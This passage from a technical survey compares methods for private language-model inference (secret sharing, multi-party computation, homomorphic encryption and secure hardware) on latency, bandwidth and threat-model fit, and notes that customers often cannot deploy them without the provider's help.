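Real-valued sharing avoids messages between servers, but the client has to take part in every layer. At 20 milliseconds per round trip, 128 exchanges add 2.6 seconds to each generated token. With open weights and two servers, the shares can be real numbers, and the client exchanges about 17 megabytes of float64 data with each server for every token. For a 1,000-token prompt, downloading both servers' answers would take nearly three minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The delays would be much shorter within a data centre, but the client would need a trusted machine there.

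Other cryptographic methods are slow for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues note that *PUMA* took about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. Al Badawi and colleagues say that homomorphic encryption takes about 10,000 times as long as ordinary inference and call this the main barrier to its use. The two-server protocol of Gupta and colleagues adds no work for the servers, so more of its disadvantage lies in having to assume that the servers do not collude.

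Secure hardware is the usual alternative when latency matters most. On NVIDIA's Hopper processors, Zhou and colleagues report an overhead below 7% for most language-model queries. The survey *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with such hardware, then adding cryptography to reduce the trust it requires, and eventually moving to homomorphic encryption. Two of the survey's authors work at Prem AI, a company that builds private AI infrastructure. In its own summary, *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, the company says that only secure hardware currently runs full-scale models with acceptable latency, and that multi-party computation takes seconds to minutes per token for large models.

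*SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yaluhin, 2026) scores five families of methods on performance, usefulness and how well their threat model fits real applications. Each family meets at most two of the three criteria. The hardware-based schemes fall short on the threat model because every one surveyed omits the side channels to which it is most exposed. Real-valued secret sharing is not among the five families.

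A customer may also be unable to choose any of these protections. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences. Customers and application developers can deploy 20 of them without the provider's help, but none of those 20 is a cryptographic or hardware method that hides the prompt from the provider. If the model's weights are open, the client can rent the servers itself. For a proprietary model, the provider has to agree to run the protocol, and with several servers it would also have to let organisations it does not control hold shares of its weights.
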